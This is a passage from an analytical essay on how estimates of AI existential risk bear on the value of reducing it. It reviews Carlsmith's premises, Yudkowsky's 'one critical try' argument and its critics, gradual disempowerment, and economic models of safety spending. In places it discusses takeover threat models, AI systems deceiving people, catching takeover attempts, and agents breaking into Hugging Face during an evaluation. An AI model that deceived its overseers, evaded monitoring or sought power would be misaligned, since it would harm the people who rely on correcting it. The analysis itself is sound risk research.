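
This particular catastrophe happens only if every premise is true, so the premises work like layers of defence, and humanity avoids it if any one of them is false. This opens the estimate to an objection that Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy". People are rarely comfortable giving any claim a probability much above 90%, so an author can lower the probability of a conclusion just by splitting the argument into more premises. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, twelve give 28% and twenty-four give 8%.

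The bias can also go the other way, since dividing survival into a long list of things that must go right would push the estimate of the risk up. To guard against both effects, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with fewer premises, and also as a case for humanity being fine. He doubted that this helped much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

Carlsmith also replies that a short argument can hide how many things must happen for its conclusion to be true, and that some events really do have many preconditions. Showing that one method is prone to bias doesn't show that guessing the answer directly is any better. When readers of a draft raised the objection, he added that most people who reject his total probably reject his premises too, rather than accepting all six numbers and refusing to multiply them. This seems right. Someone who gives each premise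 85% gets a total of 38%, and the way to settle that disagreement is to argue about the premises.

Carlsmith concedes that the objection is partly right, because the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives to. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two for the scenarios it leaves out.

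He also warns that we may treat the premises as less connected than they are, because it is hard to fully imagine a world in which the earlier ones turned out true. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows one such connection. The leading arguments for the third and fourth premises both rely on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so that AI systems with many different goals will pursue it. Thorstad thinks these arguments fail to show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too.

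Suppose Thorstad's argument persuades someone to halve the probability of the third premise, from 40% to 20%. The total falls to 2.6%. Halving the fourth probability for the same reason would lower the total to 1.3%, but may count his objection twice. The fourth probability assumes that the third premise is true and safe systems have turned out to be much harder to build, which is some evidence that Thorstad was wrong. His own list states the premises without the condition that the earlier ones hold. That works for examining them one at a time, but multiplying their probabilities requires the condition.

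These disputes don't change the fraction of risk that a given action removes. If a new training method halved the probability of the third premise and left the other conditional probabilities unchanged, it would halve the total risk, whatever the total was. But across Carlsmith's range of 0.1% to 40%, that halving would be worth between 0.0005V and 0.2V.

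## Is AI catastrophe one event with a fixed prize?

The single-hard-step model can work even if AI catastrophe happens gradually, as long as humanity ends up either keeping its future or losing it. The assumption that this future is equally valuable at every starting risk is harder to defend. If survivors of a 99% risk would build a future half as good as the one survivors of a 10% risk would build, a nine-point cut from 99% would be worth half as much as one from 10%, and the two changes that harsimony compared would no longer be equal.

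### Why there might be only one try

Yudkowsky has argued for years that humanity gets one attempt at controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that can outthink all of humanity together. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky (2026) restated the argument in four steps in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* because he thought many people in AI safety had misheard it.

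1. At some point an AI system, or a group of them, will for the first time be able to kill or permanently overpower humanity.
2. If it does so, nobody will be in a position to correct the mistake and try again.
3. What people learn by experiment about controlling such a system must therefore come from weaker ones, which can't kill everyone when an experiment goes wrong.
4. The weaker systems will differ in ways that matter, partly because a system that reasons well can tell whether it has any chance of winning.

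Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether to trust them with a billion. They may repay the ten only because stealing it isn't worth the trouble.

Yudkowsky's other examples come mostly from engineering and war. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix faults from Earth. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, after which the lander received no more updates. NASA also lost the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares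 compare relying on techniques that worked on weaker AI systems to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

The single-step model depends only on claims 1 and 2, which mean that some failure would be final. Claims 3 and 4 are reasons to think p is high, and someone who puts the risk at 5% can reject them and still use the model.

A project is a single try if failing prevents another attempt, even if the project contains many smaller tries. The founders of a shoe company can redesign a shoe as often as they like, but most of them can run out of money only once. A commenter on the post illustrated this with an asteroid. If we can send a mission, watch it fail and send another, we may get several tries before the asteroid arrives. If we build a shield close to Earth, we get only one, because we can't see whether the shield works until the asteroid arrives.

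### Will earlier failures teach enough?

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often moves from saying there is one critical try to saying people can't learn anything useful before it. Sam Marks said that the phrase "first critical try" understates the value of trial and error, and that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it. Both remarks are older than the 2026 post, and a commenter collected them in the comments there. Carlsmith adds, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, that people might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from the attempts. He also points out that humans sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where the stakes are lower.

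Yudkowsky denies ever saying that people could learn nothing. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes and still lost the Mars Observer. One of his defenders compared the critics to someone who is asked whether the month's paintings will cover the rent and answers that selling paintings brings in money.

The disagreement is therefore about how much of the risk trial and error can remove. Suppose the risk would be 40% if developers learned nothing as they went. Some of that risk comes from flaws that also appear in weaker systems, where people can find and fix them, and the rest comes from flaws that appear only in a system strong enough to win. If flaws that appear early account for 30 of the 40 percentage points, and trial and error removes nine-tenths of those, the risk falls to 13%. If they account for only 10 points, it falls to 31%. A commenter who sided with the critics noted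 that Yudkowsky's post doesn't establish how much the lessons would transfer, which seems right. The space probes show that careful people can learn a lot and still fail, but not how much of the risk comes from flaws that appear early.

Critics of the book make the same point. Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is past the point of no return. Without such a break, he thinks, developers could keep using each generation of systems to make the next one safer. Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, faults the book for not fully explaining some of its premises. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she argued that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first human-level AI is radically different from the systems before it.

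Yudkowsky answers that a gradual process can still be too fast to learn from. In 1940 the German army crossed into France one battalion after another, but France had no time to study the first and rebuild its border defences before the next arrived.

Another commenter restated the problem using control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. A system is beyond saving when it drifts off course faster than anyone can correct it. NASA lost Viking 1 because the faulty update destroyed the only means of correction, and the Mars Observer because no sensor detected the vapour building up. Whether people can correct errors in time is a better test than whether progress is smooth. Slow progress could still end in an irreversible failure if nobody monitors it, while rapid progress might not if people can detect trouble early and switch systems off. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging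 Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026, people found out within days and moved to contain them, but one recoverable failure isn't enough to tell whether an unrecoverable one will follow.

There may also be more than one critical try. Marks, replying to the 2026 post, said he expects some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each new level of capability, for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AI systems that can manage the danger from then on. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave humanity roughly a two-thirds chance of success if the only difficulties were one critical try and the usual human optimism. At those odds, two independent tries would bring the chance of failure to about 56%. After adding secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and a race between companies,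 the same commenter put the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies carry on as planned.

The single-step model can cover several tries if p is their combined risk, although the value of making one try safer then depends on how risky the others are. The AI Futures commenter described two ways to reduce the danger. If the AI were first put through tests so realistic that it couldn't recognise them as tests, the critical try would no longer be the first of its kind. Monitoring and backups could make that try less critical by turning what would have been a catastrophe into a setback.

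It is less clear that the tries would ever stop. One reader argued that building an AI that cares about people is much easier than making sure that all its successors do too, indefinitely. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that aligned superintelligence would not solve every problem created by rapid AI progress. Some of these problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Someone who accepts this can still use the single-step model for AI takeover, but has to lower V to account for the remaining dangers.

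### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) challenges the idea that there has to be a critical try. She calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She quotes Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. The alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

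Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories have used AI to make deadlier pathogens, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People normally class such problems as social or ethical risks of AI rather than existential ones, but in the story each problem makes the others worse.

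This is a thought experiment without probabilities, so it shows that the path is coherent but not that it is likely. The permanence of the collapse is the hardest part to accept, because a society that had lost its institutions but not its people might rebuild.

Suppose, though, that a serious shock is certain to come, that a healthy society would have a 2% chance of never recovering from it, and that each of five social harms doubles that chance. With all five, the risk is 64%, and eliminating any one of them lowers it by 32 percentage points. With only one, the risk is 4%, and eliminating that harm lowers it by just two points. The risk halves in both cases, but the reduction is worth 16 times as much where the risk is higher. Accumulative risk therefore doesn't change the value of a percentage point, but it does change which work can reduce p. Work on surveillance or unemployment could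 do so even if it has nothing to do with controlling a superintelligence.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people in roles such as worker, taxpayer and soldier. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does people's influence. This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. Companies might replace managers with AI because their competitors have, and governments might do the same with officials, until people can no longer reverse these changes.

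Some critics of the one-try argument find a gradual handover reassuring. One compared it to parents using genetic engineering to choose ever more capable children. The enhanced people would slowly come to hold most of the important jobs and most of the wealth, and no single birth would decide everyone else's fate. Likewise, developers could release imperfect AI systems, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next version. The reply was that the point of no return may come long before anyone notices a takeover. A few years ago, for example, little of the stock market's value depended on AI investment, but people now cite the market's dependence on it as a reason not to restrict AI.

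A gradual handover to AI gives people more chances to correct mistakes, but they have to be willing to use them, and correcting mistakes gets harder with each year that people depend on AI.

Slow routes to catastrophe can still be counted in p. But if control can always erode a little further, there may be no date when humanity has passed the step, and the risk starts to resemble one that recurs every century. It is also unclear how bad a failure through gradual disempowerment would be, since a civilisation that people no longer control might be miserable or comfortable for them.

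### When failure keeps part of the value

In the single-step model, removing one percentage point of risk is worth

0.01 × (V<sub>pass</sub> − V<sub>fail</sub>).

A single figure for V<sub>fail</sub> is good enough when all failures are alike, but if they differ, each kind needs its own figure. The next table gives three invented examples, with the value of passing set at 100 units.

| What failure leaves behind | Value of the outcome | Value of removing one percentage point |
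|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because everyone is dead | 0 | 1.0 |
| Comfortable lives, but no say over the future ever again | 40 | 0.6 |
| Vast numbers of beings in lasting misery | −100 | 2.0 |

Even extinction may not always be equally bad. An AI that killed everyone might go on to spread through space and destroy other civilisations, which a pandemic would not. On the other hand, if the AI systems that replaced humanity had good lives, some people would count those lives as having some value.

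The same p(doom) can therefore involve very different stakes. Suppose an optimist's 10% risk is entirely extinction, and reducing it to 1% is worth 9 units. A pessimist's 99% consists of 39 points of extinction and 60 points of comfortable powerlessness. A programme that removes nine points from the two outcomes in proportion to their shares is worth 6.8 units. It would be worth 9 if all nine points came from extinction and 5.4 if they all came from powerlessness. Estimates near 99% may well include more of the milder outcomes, since one way to reach such a high figure is to count more things as doom.

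An action can also do a lot of good without changing p, the probability of catastrophe. In the table, shifting one percentage point of probability from lasting misery to extinction is worth 1 unit, as much as preventing one percentage point of extinction risk.

The opposite can happen near the boundary between success and failure. An existential catastrophe destroys most of the future's value, so a future worth 40 units counts as a failure and one worth 55 as a success. An action that shifts one percentage point of probability from the first future to the second lowers p by a full point but adds only 0.15 units of expected value. Anyone who expects many outcomes near the boundary would do better to estimate the value of each outcome directly instead of sorting them into success and failure.

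### How good is the future if humanity survives?

The outcomes that count as success also vary in value. Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025) argues that survivors could achieve almost none to nearly all of the value open to them, and will probably fall far short of the best. A rich and peaceful civilisation could still waste most of its potential through one moral mistake, such as creating enormous numbers of digital minds and treating them badly.

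In the series' example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves 10% of the best possible value. The future's expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Eliminating the risk would raise that to 10%, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

A reader who works on alignment was only partly persuaded. This reader tends to value any future with some flourishing and little suffering far above an empty one, and concluded that people should lean a little towards making good futures better. The more an ordinary good future is worth, the narrower the range of V. If an ordinary good future is worth 90% of the best one, eliminating a 20% risk adds 18 percentage points of the best possible value, while perfecting the surviving futures adds only 8. The ranking of the two projects reverses with no change in the facts about AI, because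 it depends on the ethical question of whether a merely good future already contains most of what matters.

The width of the range doesn't by itself undermine the single-step model, because V is already an average over those futures. The model runs into problems when V varies with the starting risk.

### A smaller prize in a more dangerous world

We have good reason to expect a world that survives a 99% risk to have a less valuable future than one that survives a 10% risk. Whatever made AI so dangerous, such as reckless companies or governments that couldn't cooperate, would probably still be present afterward. Other dangers might remain as well.

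Suppose V is 100 units in the low-risk world and 50 in the high-risk one. Reducing the risk from 10% to 1% is worth 9 units, and reducing it from 99% to 90% is worth 4.5. A project in the high-risk world would have to reduce the risk by 18 percentage points to be worth 9 units.

Halving the risk, however, is still worth more in the high-risk world. Halving a 10% risk removes 5 percentage points, for a gain of 5 units, while halving a 99% risk removes 49.5 points, for a gain of about 25. For the two gains to be equal, V at 99% would have to fall to about a tenth of its value at 10%. V would then be inversely proportional to the risk, as it automatically is in the constant-risk model.

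The prize, V, could also rise with p. One reason for a low p is the belief that AI will never become very powerful. That world would be safer, but it would also miss the benefits powerful AI might have brought, such as cures for diseases. Someone who puts p at 99% may expect far more powerful systems, and so a larger prize for controlling them. Assuming that V falls as p rises is therefore risky without asking why p is high.

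A subtler problem is that the few worlds that survive a very dangerous situation may not be typical. Suppose someone thinks there is a 98% chance that our world is careless and a 2% chance that it is careful. A careless world has a 0.5% chance of survival and a future worth 20 units if it survives, while a careful one has a 25% chance of survival and a future worth 100. The overall risk is about 99%. If humanity survives, there is about an even chance that the world was careful, so the average surviving future is worth about 60 units.

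The nine points are worth at most 3 units, not the 5.4 given by multiplying them by the average of 60. The careful case has only a 2% probability, and humanity already survives in a quarter of it, so it can supply at most 1.5 of the nine points. At least 7.5 must come from the careless case, where survival is worth only 20 units. How much the action is worth depends on the value of the futures it saves, which can be much lower than the average value of the futures in which humanity would have survived anyway.

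### When one action changes both the risk and the prize

In these examples, the starting risk and the prize are correlated because both depend on what the world is like, but lowering the risk doesn't raise the prize. A technical fix that makes AI safer, for example, doesn't make reckless governments wiser. If the prize is 50 units, cutting the risk from 99% to 10% is therefore worth 44.5 units. Assuming that the cut also raises the prize to 100, because that is the prize in a world at 10%, would wrongly put its worth at 89.5 units, about twice as much.

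Some actions change both the risk of catastrophe and how good the future will be if we survive. The alignment researcher who commented on *Better Futures* thought that aligning AI was the key to both survival and a good future. Better institutions might also help with both. Other actions could reduce the risk but make the future worse, such as giving one government permanent control over all advanced AI.

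If an action raises the probability of survival from S<sub>0</sub> to S<sub>1</sub> and changes the prize from V<sub>0</sub> to V<sub>1</sub>, its value is

S<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>0</sub>V<sub>0</sub> = (S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>0</sub>)V<sub>0</sub> + S<sub>1</sub>(V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>0</sub>).

The first term on the right is the familiar value of reducing the risk. The second is the change in the prize multiplied by the chance that humanity survives. In the next table, the prize starts at 100 units in both worlds, so only the starting risk differs.

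| What happens to the prize | Gain from 10% to 1% | Gain from 99% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 9 | 9 |
| Rises to 110 | 18.9 | 10 |
| Falls to 80 | −10.8 | 7 |

Improving or damaging the prize matters much more in the low-risk world, because humanity will probably be there to enjoy it. An action that cuts the risk by nine percentage points but makes the future a fifth less valuable would lower expected value if the risk started at 10%, but raise it if the risk started at 99%.

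The ratios that misled harsimony determine the break-even point. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% multiplies the chance of survival by 1.1, so an optimist should give up no more than about 9% of the prize for that reduction. Cutting the risk from 99% to 90% multiplies the chance of survival by ten, so a pessimist should be willing to give up as much as 90%.

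## How much should be spent at each level of risk?

In the main economic model of spending on AI risk, the best budget rises with the starting risk, but much more slowly. If effort instead multiplies the odds of survival, the first dollar lowers the risk by the same small amount whether the starting risk is 1% or 99%. The amount people would pay for their own survival follows neither pattern, because money is of little use to someone who will probably die.

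### A budget from the value of a life

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting economic activity in response. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

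The model has a single danger, which either kills everyone or passes at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. This is a single-step model in which V is the value of the remaining lives of people who are already alive. They should keep spending until the last dollar's benefit only just covers its cost:

value of a dollar of consumption = fall in risk from one more dollar × value of surviving.

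Jones rearranges this condition into a rule of thumb:

spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness × risk × value of life.

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. If responsiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, spending should be 1.8% of a year's consumption.

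The full model also needs a rule for how spending lowers the risk. In the baseline case, no amount of money can remove half of the risk, and each year's worth of GDP halves whatever remains of the other half. If people spend y years' worth of GDP in total, a starting risk of p falls to

p × [½ + ½ × (½)<sup>y</sup>].

This is the fixed-fraction rule, with a floor below which the risk can't fall.

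At a starting risk of 1%, the paper's best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The budget is 8.3% at a starting risk of 0.5% and 23.2% at 2%. At 0.1% it is zero, because the benefit of spending even the first dollar is less than the cost.

Better technology doesn't always mean a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP removed only 20% of the removable risk, the best budget would be 7.2%, because money would achieve so little. If it removed 80%, the best budget would be 12.5%, which is below the baseline because people would need less money to remove most of that risk.

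Nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

These figures give no weight to future generations, which makes them more useful to a government. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They say the longtermist argument would require this spending even if it meant extreme sacrifices for people alive today, which a democracy can't accept.

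### A missing factor of ten

The budgets in the March 2025 version of the paper look too high on the paper's own assumptions. After allowing for the ten-year wait, Jones values a life at about 120 years' consumption, so removing all of the removable risk, which is half a percentage point, is worth 0.6 of a year's consumption. GDP and consumption are equal in the model, so spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' consumption, more than two and a half times the most people could gain.

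The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending against ten years of GDP, but the value of life in single years of consumption. Dividing the value of life by ten fixes this. With a ten-year period, this has the same effect as dividing the starting risk by ten, so the budgets of 8.3%, 15.8% and 23.2% actually correspond to starting risks of 5%, 10% and 20%.

At a starting risk of 1%, the corrected budget is zero. Spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only 0.3 of a year's consumption. Spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk reaches about 2.4%.

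So the starting risk matters more than the paper suggests. In an interview with Gilson, Jones said that large measures make sense "even if the probability is 1%". On the corrected baseline, they make sense only if spending reduces the risk considerably more effectively than he assumes, or if the calculation gives some weight to future people. Counting one future generation the size of today's population would bring the budget at a 1% risk back to a few per cent of GDP. The paper cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates should still want to spend between 8% and 16% of GDP.

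A budget of zero shouldn't be taken too literally, either. In the baseline, the first 1% of a year's GDP removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. If the cheapest safety projects do better than that, as they easily could, a small budget would be worthwhile even at a 1% risk.

### From 1% to 99%

The paper doesn't consider starting risks above 10%, but the corrected formula can be applied to them. The next table does this, and also shows what the first dollar of spending is worth under the paper's fixed-fraction rule and under the odds rule. The two rules give nearly the same value when the risk is very low.

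| Starting risk | Best budget, fixed-fraction rule (share of GDP a year) | Value of first dollar, fixed-fraction rule | Value of first dollar, odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| 5% | 8.3% | $2.10 | $2.00 |
| 10% | 15.8% | $4.20 | $3.80 |
| 50% | 32.6% | $21 | $11 |
| 90% | 38.5% | $38 | $3.80 |
| 99% | 39.4% | $42 | $0.42 |

Under the fixed-fraction rule, the first dollar is worth ten times as much at 99% as at 10%, but the best budget is only two and a half times as large. Spending a year's GDP halves the removable risk, and so halves what the next dollar can achieve. If the starting risk doubles, one more halving returns the value of the last dollar to what it was. Doubling the risk therefore never justifies spending more than one extra year's GDP, or 10% of GDP a year for ten years. It justifies rather less than that, because people miss each dollar more as their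 consumption shrinks.

The odds rule leads to a very different conclusion when the starting risk is high. Under this rule, the first dollar is worth spending only if the starting risk is between about 2.4% and 97.6%. At 99%, a bigger budget isn't worthwhile either, because even five years' worth of GDP would raise the chance of survival only from 1% to about 5%.

That could change if spending were more effective. Suppose it were twice as effective, so that spending a year's GDP doubled the odds of survival. At 99% risk, the first dollar would still be worth only 84 cents. But spending half of GDP for ten years would double the odds five times, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 24%. That gain would be worth about 29 years' consumption, and the cost would be about ten years' consumption under the paper's assumptions about how much people mind being poorer. A large program can therefore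 be worthwhile even when the first dollar alone is not.

If a dollar removed the same number of percentage points at every starting risk p, the best budget would also be the same at every p, except when p was too small to be reduced by that much. The budget therefore varies with p almost entirely because of the rule for how effort reduces risk, and Jones chose that rule without evidence about AI safety work in particular.

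A very large V also makes the starting risk matter less. If future people counted for a million times as much as everyone now alive, the best budget under the corrected formula would be about 96% of GDP at a starting risk of 1% and 98.5% at 10%. The two budgets are almost the same because the first already uses nearly all income. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could make demands of this kind.

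Jones also assumes that people will build the AI whatever the risk. In the baseline, a country that started at 99% would spend 39.4% of its GDP for ten years and still face a risk of about 53%, so not building the AI would surely be worth considering. Growiec and Prettner (2025) give a planner that option in *The Economics of p(doom)*. When nothing can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, their planner often prefers not to develop AI that could do every valuable job better than people. The planner can prefer to develop it if there is no upper limit to how good each moment of life can be, since the benefits might then outweigh the risk. If people could choose not to build the AI, the safety budget might rise with the starting risk only up to a point, after which the money would be better spent on preventing anyone from building it.

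### Paying to remove a bullet

People's willingness to pay for their own survival doesn't have to follow the single-step model, even if they are perfectly rational. The standard illustration is a puzzle that Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, credited to the economist Richard Zeckhauser. If you had to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, would you pay more to remove one bullet if the gun held four, or if it held only one?

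In Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, removing one bullet cuts your chance of dying by 16.7 percentage points, whether the gun holds one bullet or four. In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) argue that a rational person would pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only one, though most people would do the opposite. With three bullets left, you still have an even chance of dying, in which case the money would be worth less to you. They call this the "dead-anyway" effect.

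We can work this out for a player who has £90,000 and no heirs. Suppose the value of being alive is equal to the square root of the player's wealth in pounds, and being dead is worth 0. Being alive with £90,000 is then worth 300.

1. With one bullet in the gun, the player's prospects are worth five-sixths of 300, which is 250. Being certain to live with £62,500 is also worth 250, so the player would pay up to £27,500 to remove the bullet.
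2. With four bullets, the prospects are worth a third of 300, which is 100. An even chance of living with £40,000 is also worth 100, so the player would pay up to £50,000 to remove one of them.

The same method gives a price for any other change in risk, including the two that harsimony compared.

| Change in the chance of dying | Percentage points removed | Most the player would pay |
|---|---|---|
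| One bullet to none | 16.7 | £27,500 |
| Four bullets to three | 16.7 | £50,000 |
| Two bullets to none | 33.3 | £50,000 |
| 10% to 1% | 9 | £15,600 |
| 99% to 90% | 9 | £89,100 |

Removing both bullets from a gun loaded with two is worth no more to this player than removing one bullet from a gun loaded with four, although it reduces the risk by twice as much. The player would also pay almost six times as much to lower the risk from 99% to 90% as to lower it from 10% to 1%.

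The player pays more at 99% because that cut multiplies the player's chance of surviving by 10 rather than 1.1. harsimony's "10X" is therefore a reasonable guide to what one selfish person would pay, but a poor guide to how much good the cut does.

*Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Breyer and Felder, 2005) shows that, for very small reductions in risk, someone who has no heirs and can't buy insurance or annuities will pay an amount per percentage point that is inversely proportional to their chance of survival. They would pay 90 times as much per point at a 99% risk of death as at a 10% risk.

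For larger reductions in risk, another effect counteracts the dead-anyway effect. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that a person who faces a large risk alone has to pay for the whole reduction, and becomes poorer with each payment. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent one-tenth of an expected death, but few individuals facing a one-tenth chance of death could spend that much. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's calculations, either effect can be larger, and the dead-anyway effect matters more when the starting risk is high and the reduction is small.

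The dead-anyway effect can reverse for people with heirs. If a parent's death would cost the family an income, an extra dollar may do more good after the death than before it. Breyer and Felder show that such a parent may pay less per point of risk reduction as the risk rises. The empirical evidence they cite is inconclusive. In one survey, most groups offered more for the same reduction when the starting risk was lower, while a panel study found no clear sign of the dead-anyway effect.

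People also tend to value a reduction more when the starting risk is low, because they like certainty. Many would rather cut a risk from 10% to zero than from 30% to 20%, and removing the only bullet from a gun appeals for the same reason. If a poll asked people what they would pay to reduce AI risk, their answers would reflect both this preference and the dead-anyway effect, which would make them hard to use as a measure of value.

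### When everyone pays and everyone is at risk

A government shouldn't normally base its spending on the player's willingness to pay. Pratt and Zeckhauser reason that a dying patient may sensibly spend everything on a small chance of a cure, but taxpayers who will probably live still have good uses for their money. They imagine equally wealthy people agreeing on a policy before anyone knows who will be in danger. These people would spend public money so that the last dollar removes the same amount of risk wherever it goes, which saves the most lives. Removing a percentage point of risk is then worth the same at every starting risk, as in the single-step model.

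Extinction complicates this argument because, if humanity fails the step, the taxpayers die too and nobody is left to use the money the government saved. Whether this lowers the cost of spending at high risk depends on when people would otherwise have used the resources.

Suppose the money would otherwise have paid for meals and holidays before the danger arrived. People would have enjoyed those whether or not humanity later survived, so they lose as much by giving them up at a starting risk of 99% as at 10%. Jones's model includes only this kind of cost, so it has no dead-anyway effect.

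But a society could also fund the spending by running down its capital, for example by letting roads and power stations decay. That mainly hurts people who live after the danger has passed. Suppose it makes the future 1% less valuable. If the spending cuts the risk from 10% to 1%, the expected loss is 0.0099V. If it cuts the risk from 99% to 90%, the expected loss is only 0.001V, because there is still a 90% chance that nobody survives to bear it. The gain from the lower risk is 0.09V either way. The dead-anyway effect therefore applies to a whole society when it funds the spending this way.

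An impartial donor, who counts everyone's life equally, has no reason to pay more per percentage point of risk reduction because their own life is in danger. But the donor has to consider what else the money could do. Relieving someone's pain this year is worth nearly the same whatever the starting risk. If a forest takes a century to mature and its benefits come only after humanity has passed the hard step, planting it is worth 90 times as much at a 10% risk as at 99%. So the more a donor's other options depend on humanity surviving, the less a donor who thinks the risk is high gives up by funding AI safety instead.

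## Which decisions depend on the starting probability?

The starting probability matters most for actions that lower one danger and raise another, because it can determine whether they help or do harm overall. The most important case is the pace of AI development. An action that only reduces AI risk helps at every starting probability, though the probability can affect how much the action is worth.

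### The dispute over precise estimates

In the 2022 post, harsimony asked whether readers would reject any project at a risk of 1–10% but fund it at 90–99%, or the reverse. harsimony doubted that the choice of projects would change much, since people probably need to try as many approaches as possible, and quickly. To harsimony, even a 1% risk seemed enough to put AI ahead of nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, because harsimony thought each of those had less than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

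The commenter who would rather have credible estimates than billions of dollars for risk reduction works on setting priorities, and he said his experience was the opposite. Funders need the estimates to divide their budgets between causes and, more importantly, to tell whether some actions do good or harm. For example, a company considering a race to build AGI before a less scrupulous rival does has to weigh the harm the rival might do against the chance that its own haste causes a catastrophe.

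Someone in the thread also quoted Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on how much depends on the difficulty of alignment. If alignment is very hard, Karnofsky would put talent and money into persuading people to coordinate. If it isn't, he would consider a nearly opposite policy, helping the most careful developers and countries to move faster.

harsimony replied that a risk above 1% should be enough to settle such questions, because in a perfect world even a 1% chance of extinction would make companies and governments very cautious. But harsimony also accepted another commenter's suggestion that what doesn't matter is "precision beyond order-of-magnitude". That is a big concession, since 1% and 99% are almost two orders of magnitude apart.

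The best way to divide a budget between AI safety and other risks can depend on p, because spending on AI safety may remove a proportion of the risk rather than a fixed amount. Suppose £100 million spent on AI safety would remove 1% of the AI risk, whatever its level, and the same money spent on pandemics would remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk. AI safety is the better buy only if p is above 10%, since 1% of 10% is a tenth of a percentage point. The size of the total budget can also depend on p, as it does in Jones's model.

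### When the sign changes

Suppose a policy of faster AI development would add 3 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival by reducing some other danger, such as war. It would also raise AI risk by a fifth of its current level, because developers would have less time for safety work.

| Starting AI risk | Gain from the other danger | Rise in AI risk | Net change in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
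| 5% | 3 points | 1 point | +2 points |
| 15% | 3 points | 3 points | 0 |
| 50% | 3 points | 10 points | −7 points |

In general, a policy that gains g points elsewhere but raises AI risk, p, by a fraction a helps only if p is below g/a. That break-even point can be above 1%, so harsimony's answer doesn't work here. Two people who both think AI is the greatest danger humanity faces could therefore disagree about whether the policy is good.

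(The table simply adds the two effects. If humanity has to survive both dangers separately, and the other one starts at 10% and falls to 7%, the net changes are +1.9 points and −7.8, and the policy breaks even at about 14%.)

Suppose a government thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. We can work out what it would be worth to learn which is right.

1. Without more information, the policy changes the chance of survival by half of +2 plus half of −7, which is −2.5 points. The government should reject it, and gains nothing.
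2. If the government learns that the risk is 5%, it adopts the policy and gains 2 points. If it learns that the risk is 50%, it rejects the policy as before.
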